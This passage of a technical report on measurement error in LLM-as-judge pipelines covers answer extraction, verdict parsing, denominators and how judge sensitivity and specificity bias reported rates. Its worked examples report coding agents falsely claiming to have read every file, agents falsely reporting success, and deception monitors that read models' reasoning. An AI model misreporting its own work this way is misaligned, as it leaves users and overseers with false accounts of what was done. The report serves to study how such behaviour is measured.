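# Measurement error in LLM-as-judge pipelines: extraction, judge dependence, repeat judging and the reporting of rates

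## What a judged rate is and how it is produced

Studies of AI systems often report how frequently a model does something, such as answer correctly, comply with a harmful request, or misdescribe its own work. When the outputs are free text, no simple program can count these cases reliably, and there are usually too many outputs for people to read. Researchers therefore instruct a second large language model (LLM) to label each output, and report the share of outputs that received a particular label. This practice is commonly called LLM-as-a-judge. In this report, a *judge* is the labelling model, or a classifier or keyword rule in the same role, and a *verdict* is the label it gives one output.

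OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports deception rates of about 4.8% for o3 and about 2.1% for the newer gpt-5-thinking in conversations representative of real use. Both rates come from counting flags raised by a monitor that read the models' written reasoning, so they depend on the monitor as well as on the models. Any such rate depends on the *judge configuration*: the judge model and its version, the prompt, the rubric (the written criteria), the scale and threshold, the sampling settings and the code that reads the judge's reply.

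LLM judges spread because the alternatives did badly on free text. Exact matching works when the answer is a letter or a number. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, argued that neither hand-written rules nor word-overlap scores could grade open-ended conversation, and that human rating was slow and costly. In their tests, GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. String matching still fails on free text. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two small models on trivia answers and counted how often they gave in. A reply like "it's not Mars, it's Venus" gives in but still contains the right answer, Mars, so a substring match misses it. Switching to an LLM judge raised the measured rate of giving in by about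 18 points for one model and 24 for the other.

### One output, from agent to percentage

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often coding agents misreport the scope of their own work. A single run from the study goes through every stage discussed here.

The first stage is generation. Claude Opus 5, working in its own command-line tool, received 221 source files of a payments service and a request to decide whether to release it. The evaluation software recorded every tool call, result and message. The tool has no setting to fix the random seed, so nobody can reproduce the exact transcript, and Smyth and colleagues ran each pairing of model and task 20 times.

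The next step is extraction, in which code pulls from the transcript whatever the verdict will rest on. Here it extracted the agent's final report, in which the agent told the user it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", and a list of the 175 files whose contents had reached the agent. The code built this list by searching the tool results for lines unique to each file. On a multiple-choice test, the extractor only has to find the chosen letter. How much extraction matters depends on how cleanly the outputs are formatted. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), which tests models on spotting insecure code, three LLM judges read each full analysis. When the analysis contained a clear verdict line, the judges agreed with it on a median of 96.8% to 99.9% of samples per model, but when it had none, the score depended on which judge read it.

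The judge, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, does the classification. It received the agent's report and lists of the files the agent had and had not touched, but not the transcript. It had to decide whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or explicitly claimed a full reading, and it chose the third label.

The judge replies in text, and a parser has to turn that text into a label. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges, accepts "Response A" as a vote for A, but it treats conflicting decisions and unfilled templates as invalid and never infers a verdict from free prose. In an early run by Aamir and Bin Adil, however, the parser looked for the word CORRECT before it looked for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the parser labelled every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT, and a very small model appeared to score 100% on trivia.

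Some outputs never get a usable verdict, and somebody has to decide what happens to them. In the overclaiming study Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks, so it contributed 40 runs where the other models contributed 100. Practice varies:

- *StemBind* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, counts a malformed answer as wrong.
- *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, drops it. That is nearly harmless for most of its data, but it removes 310 of 5,000 answers by one model on a mathematics set, mostly because of complicated notation, so the survivors are not a random sample.
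- *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which varies the judge of a chatbot benchmark, treats an unreadable verdict as missing and then removes that prompt from every comparison involving the affected condition. This costs data but keeps each comparison on a common set of prompts.

The choice matters most when judges differ in how often they fail. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's plain-text verdicts failed to parse, compared with almost none of another's.

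The last step is aggregation. Smyth and colleagues had 1,140 runs. In 774 of them, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 409 of those 774, it explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. The explicit claims make up 35.9% of all runs and 52.8% of the incomplete ones. Adding the other 213 runs raises these figures to 54.6% and 80.4%. All four percentages come from the same verdicts. The paper leads with 80.4%, which makes that its *headline rate*. Readers who remember only the number will probably forget that its denominator excludes runs in which the agent opened every file.

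### Re-scoring and re-generation

Because the stages run in sequence, an experimenter can change one and measure the effect on the rate. The meaning of the result depends on which stage changed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, distinguishes re-scoring from re-generation. *Re-scoring* applies a new extractor, judge or counting rule to stored outputs. *Re-generation* produces new outputs, which is necessary after changing the task prompt or the sampling settings of the model under test.

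Only re-scoring isolates the judge. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, make this plain by writing the success rate of attacks on a model as a function of the evaluator, their word for the judge:

$$\text{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big(x_i, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th attack prompt, $M(x_i)$ is the model's response, and $E$ returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. If the responses stay fixed and $E$ changes, any change in the rate comes from $E$. If the model is also queried again, $M(x_i)$ changes too, and the change in the rate combines both effects. With 1,000 outputs and an observed rate around 12%, sampling alone will typically make two fresh batches scored by the same judge differ by about 1.5 percentage points.

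The effect of swapping one deterministic parser for another can be measured exactly, but an LLM judge may return a different verdict when it scores the same text again. A single re-scoring therefore includes some of the judge's own noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* runs each judge set-up several times so that disagreement between set-ups can be compared with disagreement between runs of the same set-up.

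Re-scoring is also much faster than generating new transcripts, provided the raw outputs were kept. Aamir and Bin Adil needed hours of computing to produce their transcripts but only minutes to grade them again, at roughly 1,000 judge calls per model. Each time they corrected their labels, they only had to re-grade the existing transcripts.

### True rate, observed rate and the two-by-two table

This report uses one hypothetical example from here on. A laboratory has 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work and wants to know the share in which the agent misreported what it had done. Careful human labelling under a written definition would find misreporting in 8.75% of them, but the laboratory does not know this. It can choose between two judges. Judge 1 gives a rate of 12%, and judge 2 gives about 7%.

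The 8.75% is the *true rate*, the share of outputs that are positive under the reference standard. "Positive" means that the property in question is present. The 12% and the 7% are *observed rates*, the shares that each judge labels positive. The following table crosses judge 1's verdicts with the reference labels. Its counts are expected values rounded to whole transcripts, so the positives add up to 87 rather than 87.5.

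| | Agent misreported (reference) | Agent reported accurately (reference) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: positive | 74 true positives | 46 false positives | 120 |
| Judge 1: negative | 13 misses | 867 true negatives | 880 |
| Total | 87 | 913 | 1,000 |

Two numbers describe the judge's errors. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of truly positive outputs that the judge labels positive. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative outputs that it labels negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write sensitivity as $q_1 = \Pr(\hat Z = 1 \mid Z = 1)$ and specificity as $q_0 = \Pr(\hat Z = 0 \mid Z = 0)$, where $Z$ is the reference label and $\hat Z$ is the verdict. Unless both equal 1, the observed rate is generally a biased estimate of the true rate. Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a *calibration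 set*, which is a set of outputs that have both a verdict and a reference label.

| Quantity | Calculation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | all judge positives / all outputs | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | true positives / all truly positive | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | true negatives / all truly negative | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Precision | true positives / all judge positives | 0.62 | 0.87 |
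| Cohen's kappa | see below | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Judge 2 misses about 26 of the misreporting transcripts, twice as many as judge 1, but its observed rate is closer to the truth. This is because it raises only about 9 false alarms, so its misses exceed its false alarms by 17, whereas judge 1's false alarms exceed its misses by 33. A rate can therefore be nearly right when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, and the judge that finds more of the real cases can give the worse estimate of how many there are.

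*Precision* is the share of the judge's positives that are truly positive. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends on how common the property is. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on agents that falsely report success, compares GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on agents' reports with human labels. The model matched the label on 316 of 325 false completion reports and 248 of 259 honest reports of failure, which gives a sensitivity of 0.97, a specificity of 0.96 and a precision of about 0.97. But more than half of that sample was positive. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge's precision would fall to about 0.69 on the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts, where positives are rarer. OpenAI reports that its deception monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The recall may well carry over to real traffic, but the precision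 will do so only if deception is about as common there as in the dataset. The system card gives neither the dataset's mix nor the monitor's specificity.

Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which judge and reference give the same label, has a related weakness. Judge 1 agrees with the reference on 94.1% of the transcripts, which sounds excellent until one notices that a "judge" answering "no misreporting" every time would reach 91.25%. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes, then

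$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For judge 1, chance agreement is $0.12 \times 0.0875 + 0.88 \times 0.9125 \approx 0.81$, and kappa is 0.68. The judge that always outputs "no" has a kappa of exactly zero. The *MCAIR* judge's raw agreement of 96.6% is only slightly higher than judge 1's, but its kappa is about 0.93 because chance agreement is much lower on its balanced sample.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, found that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate by tens of percentage points. For example, in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of LLMs checked a grammar benchmark for faulty items and flagged 1.7% of them, while human judges put the share at 5.5%. The panel looked accurate because most items were fine, but it cannot have caught even a third of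 the faulty ones. Kappa, however, does not show whether a judge's errors push a rate up or down, which one needs to know to interpret the rate.

### Why verdicts on the same output differ

Some disagreement is random variation. A judge given the same question twice may return different answers, mostly on borderline cases. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of their 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs. Averaging over repeats reduces this noise, but the average converges on the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong.

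Repeat judging does not reveal systematic error, where a judge habitually gives the same wrong answer. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped their order, one early model, Claude-v1, picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* reports that two judges in production use had severe position bias even though their verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. Agreement between two judges is not much protection either, since both can make the same mistake. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses. On a smaller audited sample, each agreed with the majority of three human annotators only about 91% of the time.

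The remaining possibility is that the labellers made no errors but applied different definitions. One agent in the overclaiming study wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent did not mention that it had left 85 of them unread. Smyth and colleagues class this as an omission, which counts towards the 80.4% but not the 52.8%. The choice of definition can reverse a comparison between models. Among incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 explicitly overclaimed in 59.0% and Grok-4.6 in 9.8%. If omissions also count, Opus stays at 59.0% while Grok rises to 75.6%. A better judge would not settle which comparison is right, because the two comparisons use different definitions of misreporting.

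*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human labels used as ground truth are noisy too, because evaluators often disagree on subjective or subtle tasks. Lee and colleagues state that they assume such disagreement is absent or handled by a fixed protocol. A "true rate" is therefore true only relative to a definition and a procedure for applying it. In the example of the 1,000 transcripts, the definition and procedure are fixed, and the two judges use the same definition as the human labellers. The gap between 12% and 7% is then systematic error that comes entirely from the judges' different sensitivities and specificities.

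## Extracting answers and parsing verdicts

In the laboratory example, both judges gave a readable verdict on every transcript. In real pipelines, answer extraction and verdict parsing both lose or misread some of their input. Re-scoring can fix many of these errors with little effort, but they are hard to notice because a broken extractor still produces an ordinary-looking percentage.

### How extractors find an answer

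Most extractors are *regular expressions* (regexes), which are patterns that match strings of characters. A regex can look for "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D and return that letter. This works only if the model writes its answer in the expected form, so researchers usually tell it which form to use. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which merges 54 benchmarks into a collection called BenchHub, asks for the answer inside LaTeX's "boxed" command.

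Models often ignore these instructions. Many pipelines therefore use a *fallback cascade*, which tries a strict pattern first and moves to looser ones if it finds nothing. Berriche and colleagues print one for multiple-choice questions. It looks in turn for:

- a line with "Answer:" and a letter;
- a line that consists of one letter;
- a line that starts with a letter from A to D, unless a closing bracket follows;
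- any standalone letter from A to D, starting from the end of the response.

Each step recovers more answers and makes more mistakes. As printed, the third step reads a line that begins with "Because" as the answer B. The fourth ignores case, so it can mistake the English article "a" for option A.

The alternative is an LLM extractor, a model that reads the response and returns the answer in it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a regex cascade backed by GPT-4o-mini as an LLM extractor and obtained an answer from 99.9% of responses. Other pipelines merge extraction and grading into a single call, in which the judge checks the response against the correct answer.

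Extraction methods can give very different results on the same response. Suppose the correct answer to a security question is B, and a model writes, "The answer is **B**, since the server never checks the token. A and C treat the symptom, and D only matters on older versions."

| Extractor | What it looks for | What it returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | a line of the form "Answer: X" | nothing | wrong or missing |
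| Last match | the last standalone letter from A to D | D | wrong |
| LLM extractor | the option the response settles on | B | correct |

The model answered correctly, but two of the three extractors fail to extract its answer. The last-match error is harder to catch because the extracted D looks like any other wrong answer, whereas the strict rule leaves a countable blank.

### An audit of eight benchmarks

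Berriche and colleagues measured what choices like these do to published benchmarks. They ran 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, and wrote the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as five nested functions:

$$S_b(m) = A_b\Big(E_b\big(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))\big)\Big)$$

From the inside out, $D_b$ is the dataset, $P_b$ the prompt, $I_b$ the inference procedure (sampling settings, length limit, stop sequences), $E_b$ extraction and scoring, and $A_b$ the aggregation into one number. Changing any of the five can change the score even if the model stays the same. The audit breaks the last four stages into nine settings, such as the extraction rule and the choice of denominator, which makes 72 settings across the eight benchmarks. The documentation left 36 of them undefined, so anyone rebuilding the benchmarks from it would have to guess half of the settings.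 For another eight, the documentation contradicted the released code or examples, or had no code to back it.

To isolate the effect of extraction, the auditors re-scored the models' responses under different rules. The code for RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, already computes three scores for every response and doesn't label any of them as official. Exact match accepts only the bare answer, prefix match accepts a response that begins with the answer, and the third rule uses a regex to search for a letter. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest of the three scores.

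| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regex | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 0.8 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% | 0.9 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.2% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 24.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% | 25.4 |
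| Gemma-4 | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 43.6 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% | 75.2 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 79.7 |

Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scores 0.3% or 80.0% on the same output, depending on how its answers are extracted. It often gives the correct letter and then continues in prose, which exact match counts as wrong.

The choice of extraction rule moves five models' scores by less than 2 points and the other five models' scores by more than 24. The audit's median extractor gap of 1.3 points therefore makes extraction look less important than it is for half the models. That figure matches the median difference between exact and prefix matching alone. Taking the largest gap among all three rules raises the median to about 13, mainly because GPT-OSS fails exact and prefix matching equally, so its gap appears only when the third rule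 is included. When values split into two groups like this, the median depends mostly on which group the middle models fall in.

The split also means that an extractor tested only on a couple of leading models may still fail on other models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow the format so closely that almost any rule works for them. The audit found the same pattern on a CTI-Bench task that asks for a vulnerability's severity in a standard notation, the CVSS vector. One rule reads only the final line, and another takes the last vector anywhere in the response. Among responses where at least one rule found a vector, the two rules disagreed on 30.4% overall, 96.5% for Primus-Merged and none for GPT-5.4. In one Primus-Merged response, the correct vector came early and was followed by unrelated text about a "course unit", so the final-line rule found nothing.

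Re-scoring only helps if the response contains an answer. The prompt of CyberMetric, another of the eight, ends with the template "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 repeatedly copied the X literally, and Foundation-Sec returned an empty response to 490 of 500 questions. They scored 4.0% and 1.0%, against a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. Under the audit's standardised pipeline, which removes the placeholder and generates new responses, the two models scored 95.2% and 85.2%.

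Extraction errors can ruin a single score, but in this audit, changing the prompts and generation settings reordered the models more than changing the extraction method did on five of the eight benchmarks. The auditors first changed how the responses were generated while keeping one regex, then kept the responses and replaced the regex with an LLM judge. On AthenaBench, the rank correlation between the old and new orderings (where 1 means an identical order) was 0.34 after the generation change and 0.99 after the extraction change. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, both changes scrambled the ranking, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.20 respectively.

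### Parsing failures and matching failures

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 open models on 15 common tasks and found many regex scoring errors, even though ordinary benchmarks have fewer of the codes and vectors that fill cybersecurity answers. A regex pipeline can fail to credit a correct answer in two ways. In a *parsing failure*, the regex finds no answer. In a *matching failure*, it finds the answer but the pipeline doesn't match it to the reference, as can happen with "2.00" and "2$". The reference labels came from another LLM, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations.

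| Model and type of task | Change in accuracy under regex scoring (points) | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, open-form mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

A common check on an extractor is the share of responses it can parse. Every Gemma-3 27B response to passage questions could be parsed, yet the pipeline understated the model's accuracy by almost 29 points. The answers followed the required format but were often too wordy for the text-overlap score that compares them with the reference. A low parse rate can also suggest a larger loss of accuracy than actually occurs. Over 60% of Llama-3 70B's mathematics responses couldn't be parsed, but its measured accuracy fell by only 29 points as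 a result, because an unparsed response lowers the score only if its answer was correct.

These losses affect models unequally, so they distort comparisons. On multiple-choice tasks, regex scoring lowers Qwen-3 32B by almost 18 places in a ranking of 36 and raises Gemma-3 4B by about six.

As a remedy, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small text classifier (210 million parameters) to decide whether a response matches the reference answer. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the classifier agrees with the reference labels on 98.5% of responses, compared with 88.1% for the regex pipeline. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the figures are 88.2% and 67.0%. The same LLM labelled both the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned that LLM's mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. The human check suggests that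 this effect is at most a few percentage points, which is small compared with the 21-point gain on CoQA.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a multilingual European model, avoids this problem by comparing both kinds of scoring directly with human labels. An annotator checked 1,200 responses, 100 from each of three models on each of four benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B scored 57% with the regex, 92.3% with a panel of three LLM judges, and 92% with the annotator. On MMLU, Gemma-3-27B led Qwen-3-32B by 80% to 79% with the regex, because it followed the format more strictly, but Qwen led by 85% to 80% with the annotator. A hundred questions are too few to rank two models this close together, but they are enough to show the extraction error because the regex and the annotator scored the same responses.

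#### A case where rankings survived

In the Korean part of *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, improving answer extraction barely changed the ranking of the 15 models. The original extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses but only 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers then improved the Korean fallback rules and re-scored everything, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99. One table puts Gemma's failure rate after the change at 1.14%, but another lists 43.4% of its Korean responses as still unparsed.

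This supports the paper's conclusion that extraction does not explain why models rank differently in Korean and English, but it does not show that the original scores were accurate. Rank correlation changes little when an error is concentrated in one model. With 15 models, the correlation is still 0.99 if one model climbs two places and the two it overtakes each drop one. The paper attributes most of the remaining difference to Gemma-3-4B's corrected position. The original scores would have badly misled a reader who wanted to know how good that model is at Korean.

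The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two. They count the rest as wrong, partly because giving an answer in the requested form tests whether a model can follow instructions in that language. *EuroLLM-22B* argues instead that formatting belongs in instruction-following benchmarks and should not affect other scores. Berriche and colleagues checked all eight of their benchmarks and found that none was meant to measure format compliance. Both positions are workable, but the resulting scores measure different things. A score that penalises formatting can indicate how useful a model would be in software that requires a fixed format, but it is weak evidence about what the model knows.

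### Unparseable answers and the denominator

When some answers can't be parsed, the score depends on whether they are included in the denominator. If $c$ answers are correct, $v$ are parseable and $n$ is the number of questions, the score can be $c/v$ or $c/n$. On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the type of weakness behind a vulnerability, Gemma-4 produced two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score is 100% under the benchmark's convention, $c/v$, and 0.2% under $c/n$.

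This is the extreme case, but the effect is common. Berriche and colleagues list 19 combinations of model and task in which the scores computed with the two denominators differ by more than 5 points. For example, Primus-Nemotron's score on a set of questions about software weaknesses drops from 100.0% to 9.4% when the denominator changes. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in the list.

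The auditors adopt $c/n$ as their standard. It is the safer choice because a model cannot raise its score by answering only the questions it finds easy. Still, 0.2% is no better a measure of Gemma-4's skill than 100%. The model scored 70.9% on the same task under the standardised pipeline, with new responses. If the extractor never credits a wrong answer, the true score for the stored responses lies between $c/n$ and $(c + n - v)/n$. For Gemma-4 that range is 0.2% to 100%, so the original run contains practically no information about its accuracy.

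### When an LLM extractor repairs the answer

LLM extractors avoid most of these losses, but unlike a regex, they can often answer the question themselves. Suppose the response to the invented security question had stopped after "the server never checks the token", without naming an option. An extractor that sees the four options may well return B because it fits, which solves the last step of the problem instead of reading the answer. If the model reasoned its way to B but wrote C by mistake, an extractor might also correct the slip. Both errors raise the score, probably most for weak, rambling models, whose responses leave more to fill in.

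A judge is more likely to fill gaps in a response when its prompt also contains the correct answer, as it does in the cybersecurity audit and in *EuroLLM-22B*. The EuroLLM prompt asks whether the response and the reference mean the same, and has no rule against filling gaps. The audit's prompt, written for GPT-5.4 as judge, instructs it to extract the answer verbatim and adds "DO NOT correct, infer, or improve the answer". This worked as intended in at least one case. Llama-3.3 named the correct weakness early on, then gave contradictory alternatives without settling on any, and the judge recorded that there was no answer.

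Berriche and colleagues also tested how well the judge kept to its instructions. Human checkers agreed with it on all 80 decisions in a random sample, but most responses are easy to read, so a random sample tests few difficult ones. The auditors therefore drew 120 more decisions from two groups where errors were likely: 1,733 calls in which the judge had found no answer, and 50,456 calls (about 12% of the multiple-choice total) in which its verdict contradicted a regex. Two annotators found the judge right on 113 of the 120, or 94.2%. Its seven errors included crediting an answer the model had never committed to and missing a real answer buried in stray output. Two of the seven came from a known mismatch between true/false answers and letters, which the auditors corrected before computing scores.

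These two groups of hard cases make up only about 11% of the judge's calls. If the 6% error rate holds across both, they produce wrong verdicts on roughly 0.6% of responses, and some of those errors cancel. For this judge and this prompt, repair is a minor problem compared with the differences between regexes.

The human labels in *EuroLLM-22B* allow a rougher check. Across 12 model-benchmark pairs, the LLM panel scored higher than the annotator six times, lower three times and the same three times. The largest excess was 2 points. In one of the cases where the panel scored higher, Gemma-3-27B on the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, the regex agreed with the annotator on every response, so the extra credit came from the LLM judges. These results suggest that the panel is generous, but 100 responses per pair are too few to establish it, and a judge can be generous without repairing anything.

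Some audits cannot detect repair. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 items and report 98.7% agreement between annotator and extractor. For all but one of their benchmarks, though, they reviewed only items that the pipeline had marked as wrong or unextractable. Such a review finds correct answers that the pipeline lost, but it misses repaired answers because the pipeline marks them as correct. A more direct test would be to take stored responses, delete or change the final answer, and count how often the extractor still returns the correct option.

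### Verdicts that the parser cannot read

The judge's own reply also has to be parsed. Judges usually follow formats better than the models they label. In the cybersecurity audit, which used GPT-5.4 as the judge, fewer than 0.01% of replies over 486,620 calls needed the parser's more tolerant fallback. Other judges do much worse. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of one judge's plain-text verdicts were unreadable. A well-formed reply can also contain the wrong verdict, as happened with the mismatch between true/false answers and letters.

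A verdict can be missing because the reply is malformed, the reply hit its length limit before reaching the label, or the call to the judge failed. The judge may also refuse, for example when the text it has to label contains instructions for building a weapon. These cases are easy to count in principle, but a *silent default*, meaning code that assigns a label when it finds none, hides them. For example, a parser that records "positive" if the reply contains "yes" and "negative" otherwise will record refusals, cut-off replies and failed calls as negative verdicts, with nothing to distinguish them from real ones.

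The cybersecurity audit contains an example of this in answer extraction. SecEval, one of the eight benchmarks, limits responses to five tokens (word fragments), but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code stored the error messages as responses, searched them for letters from A to D, and gave GPT-5.4 an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

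Judge failures should be handled differently from failures by the model under test. Berriche and colleagues count an unreadable answer from the model as wrong, but if the judge fails, they remove the question from both numerator and denominator. This is sensible, since a judge crash is not evidence about whether the answer was right. The rule for judge failures did not affect their results because the judge never failed in this way.

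When failures are frequent, every policy builds in an assumption about the missing verdicts. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let $N$ be the number of outputs, $p$ the number of positive verdicts and $u$ the number of outputs without a usable verdict. If the judge had given a readable verdict on everything, its observed rate $r$ would have satisfied

$$\frac{p}{N} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{p+u}{N}$$

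The lower end counts every missing verdict as negative, and the upper end counts every one as positive. Dropping the missing verdicts gives $p/(N-u)$, which always lies between the two. The next table applies this to the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts, assuming that 12% of judge 1's readable verdicts are positive.

| Unusable verdicts | Positive verdicts | Counted as negative | Dropped | Counted as positive |
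|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 119 | 11.9% | 12.0% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 114 | 11.4% | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| 240 | 91 | 9.1% | 12.0% | 33.1% |

The rate after dropping unusable verdicts is 12.0% in every row, so it doesn't show how many were dropped. The distance between the bounds equals the share of verdicts that are unusable. For a fairly rare property, nearly all of that distance lies above the reported rate, because counting every missing verdict as negative lowers an already low rate only slightly, while counting every one as positive raises it much more.

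Dropping missing outputs gives an accurate rate only if they are positive about as often as the rest. That is plausible for random network failures and much less so for refusals. If a judge tends to refuse when a response is harmful, dropping its refusals leaves harmful responses out of the count. In the middle row, if 40 of the 50 missing verdicts should have been positive, the rate would be 15.4% instead of 12.0%.

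With 50 missing verdicts, the simplest solution is to run the judge again on those transcripts and have a person read whatever still fails. With 240, a person can read a random sample of the failures instead. If 15 out of 60 sampled failures are positive, about 60 of the 240 probably are, and the estimate becomes $(91 + 60)/1000 = 15.1\%$. This estimate mixes the judge's verdicts with a person's, so the two components should also be reported separately.

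The bounds account only for missing verdicts, not for readable verdicts that are wrong. The wrong verdicts matter more in this example, where the laboratory's true rate of 8.75% is below the lower bound in all three rows.

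## How judge errors bias a rate, and how to correct for them

Even when every verdict is readable, the laboratory's two judges give rates of 12% and 7% when the true rate is 8.75%. These errors result from the judges' imperfect sensitivity and specificity. If the laboratory knew both values for either judge, it could calculate the true rate from that judge's figure. But it has to estimate them from human labels, which is the main difficulty in correcting the rate.

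### How errors become bias

An output can receive a positive verdict in two ways. Either it is truly positive and the judge catches it, or it is truly negative and the judge raises a false alarm. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the observed rate $p$ is on average

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

For judge 1 this gives $0.85 \times 0.0875 + 0.05 \times 0.9125 = 0.120$, and for judge 2, $0.70 \times 0.0875 + 0.01 \times 0.9125 = 0.070$. Subtracting the true rate leaves the bias:

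$$p - \theta = (1-q_0)(1-\theta) - (1-q_1)\,\theta$$

The bias is the share of false alarms minus the share of misses. When a behaviour is rare, the judge has many negatives on which to raise false alarms and few positives to miss, so the observed rate is usually too high. When the behaviour is common, misses outnumber false alarms and the rate is too low. The two cancel at a crossover point, which Lee and colleagues give as

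$$\theta^* = \frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}$$

The crossover is 25% for judge 1 and 3.2% for judge 2.

| True rate | Judge 1 reports | Judge 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 8.75% | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 77.0% | 63.1% |

Whether a rate counts as rare therefore depends on the judge. Judge 2 raises so few false alarms that 8.75% is above its crossover, so it understates the rate. Judge 1 would report 5% even if the agent never misreported, so an observed rate of 5% or 6% from a judge like this is little evidence that the behaviour exists.

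Judge errors also shrink the differences between observed rates. Each extra percentage point in the true rate adds only $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ points to the observed rate. This quantity, *Youden's J*, is 0.80 for judge 1 and 0.69 for judge 2. Suppose one agent misreports in 5% of its transcripts and another in 15%. If judge 1 has the same error rates on both agents, the observed rates will be 9% and 17%, so a threefold difference looks less than twofold.

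The size of the distortion has a simpler expression too. The share of outputs that are true positives equals the sensitivity times the true rate, and it also equals the precision times the observed rate. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{true rate}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}}$$

The ratio of a judge's reported rate to the true rate equals its sensitivity (recall) divided by its precision. These quantities are standard in epidemiology and appear, for example, in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. The ratio is 0.85/0.62, or 1.37, for judge 1 and 0.70/0.87, or 0.80, for judge 2. A judge gets the rate right when its sensitivity equals its precision, even if both are low. OpenAI's deception monitor, with a recall of 84% and a precision of 81% on an internal dataset, would overstate the rate in that dataset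 by about 4% of its value. If precision fell to 42% in real traffic because deception is rarer there, the monitor's reported rate would be twice the true rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

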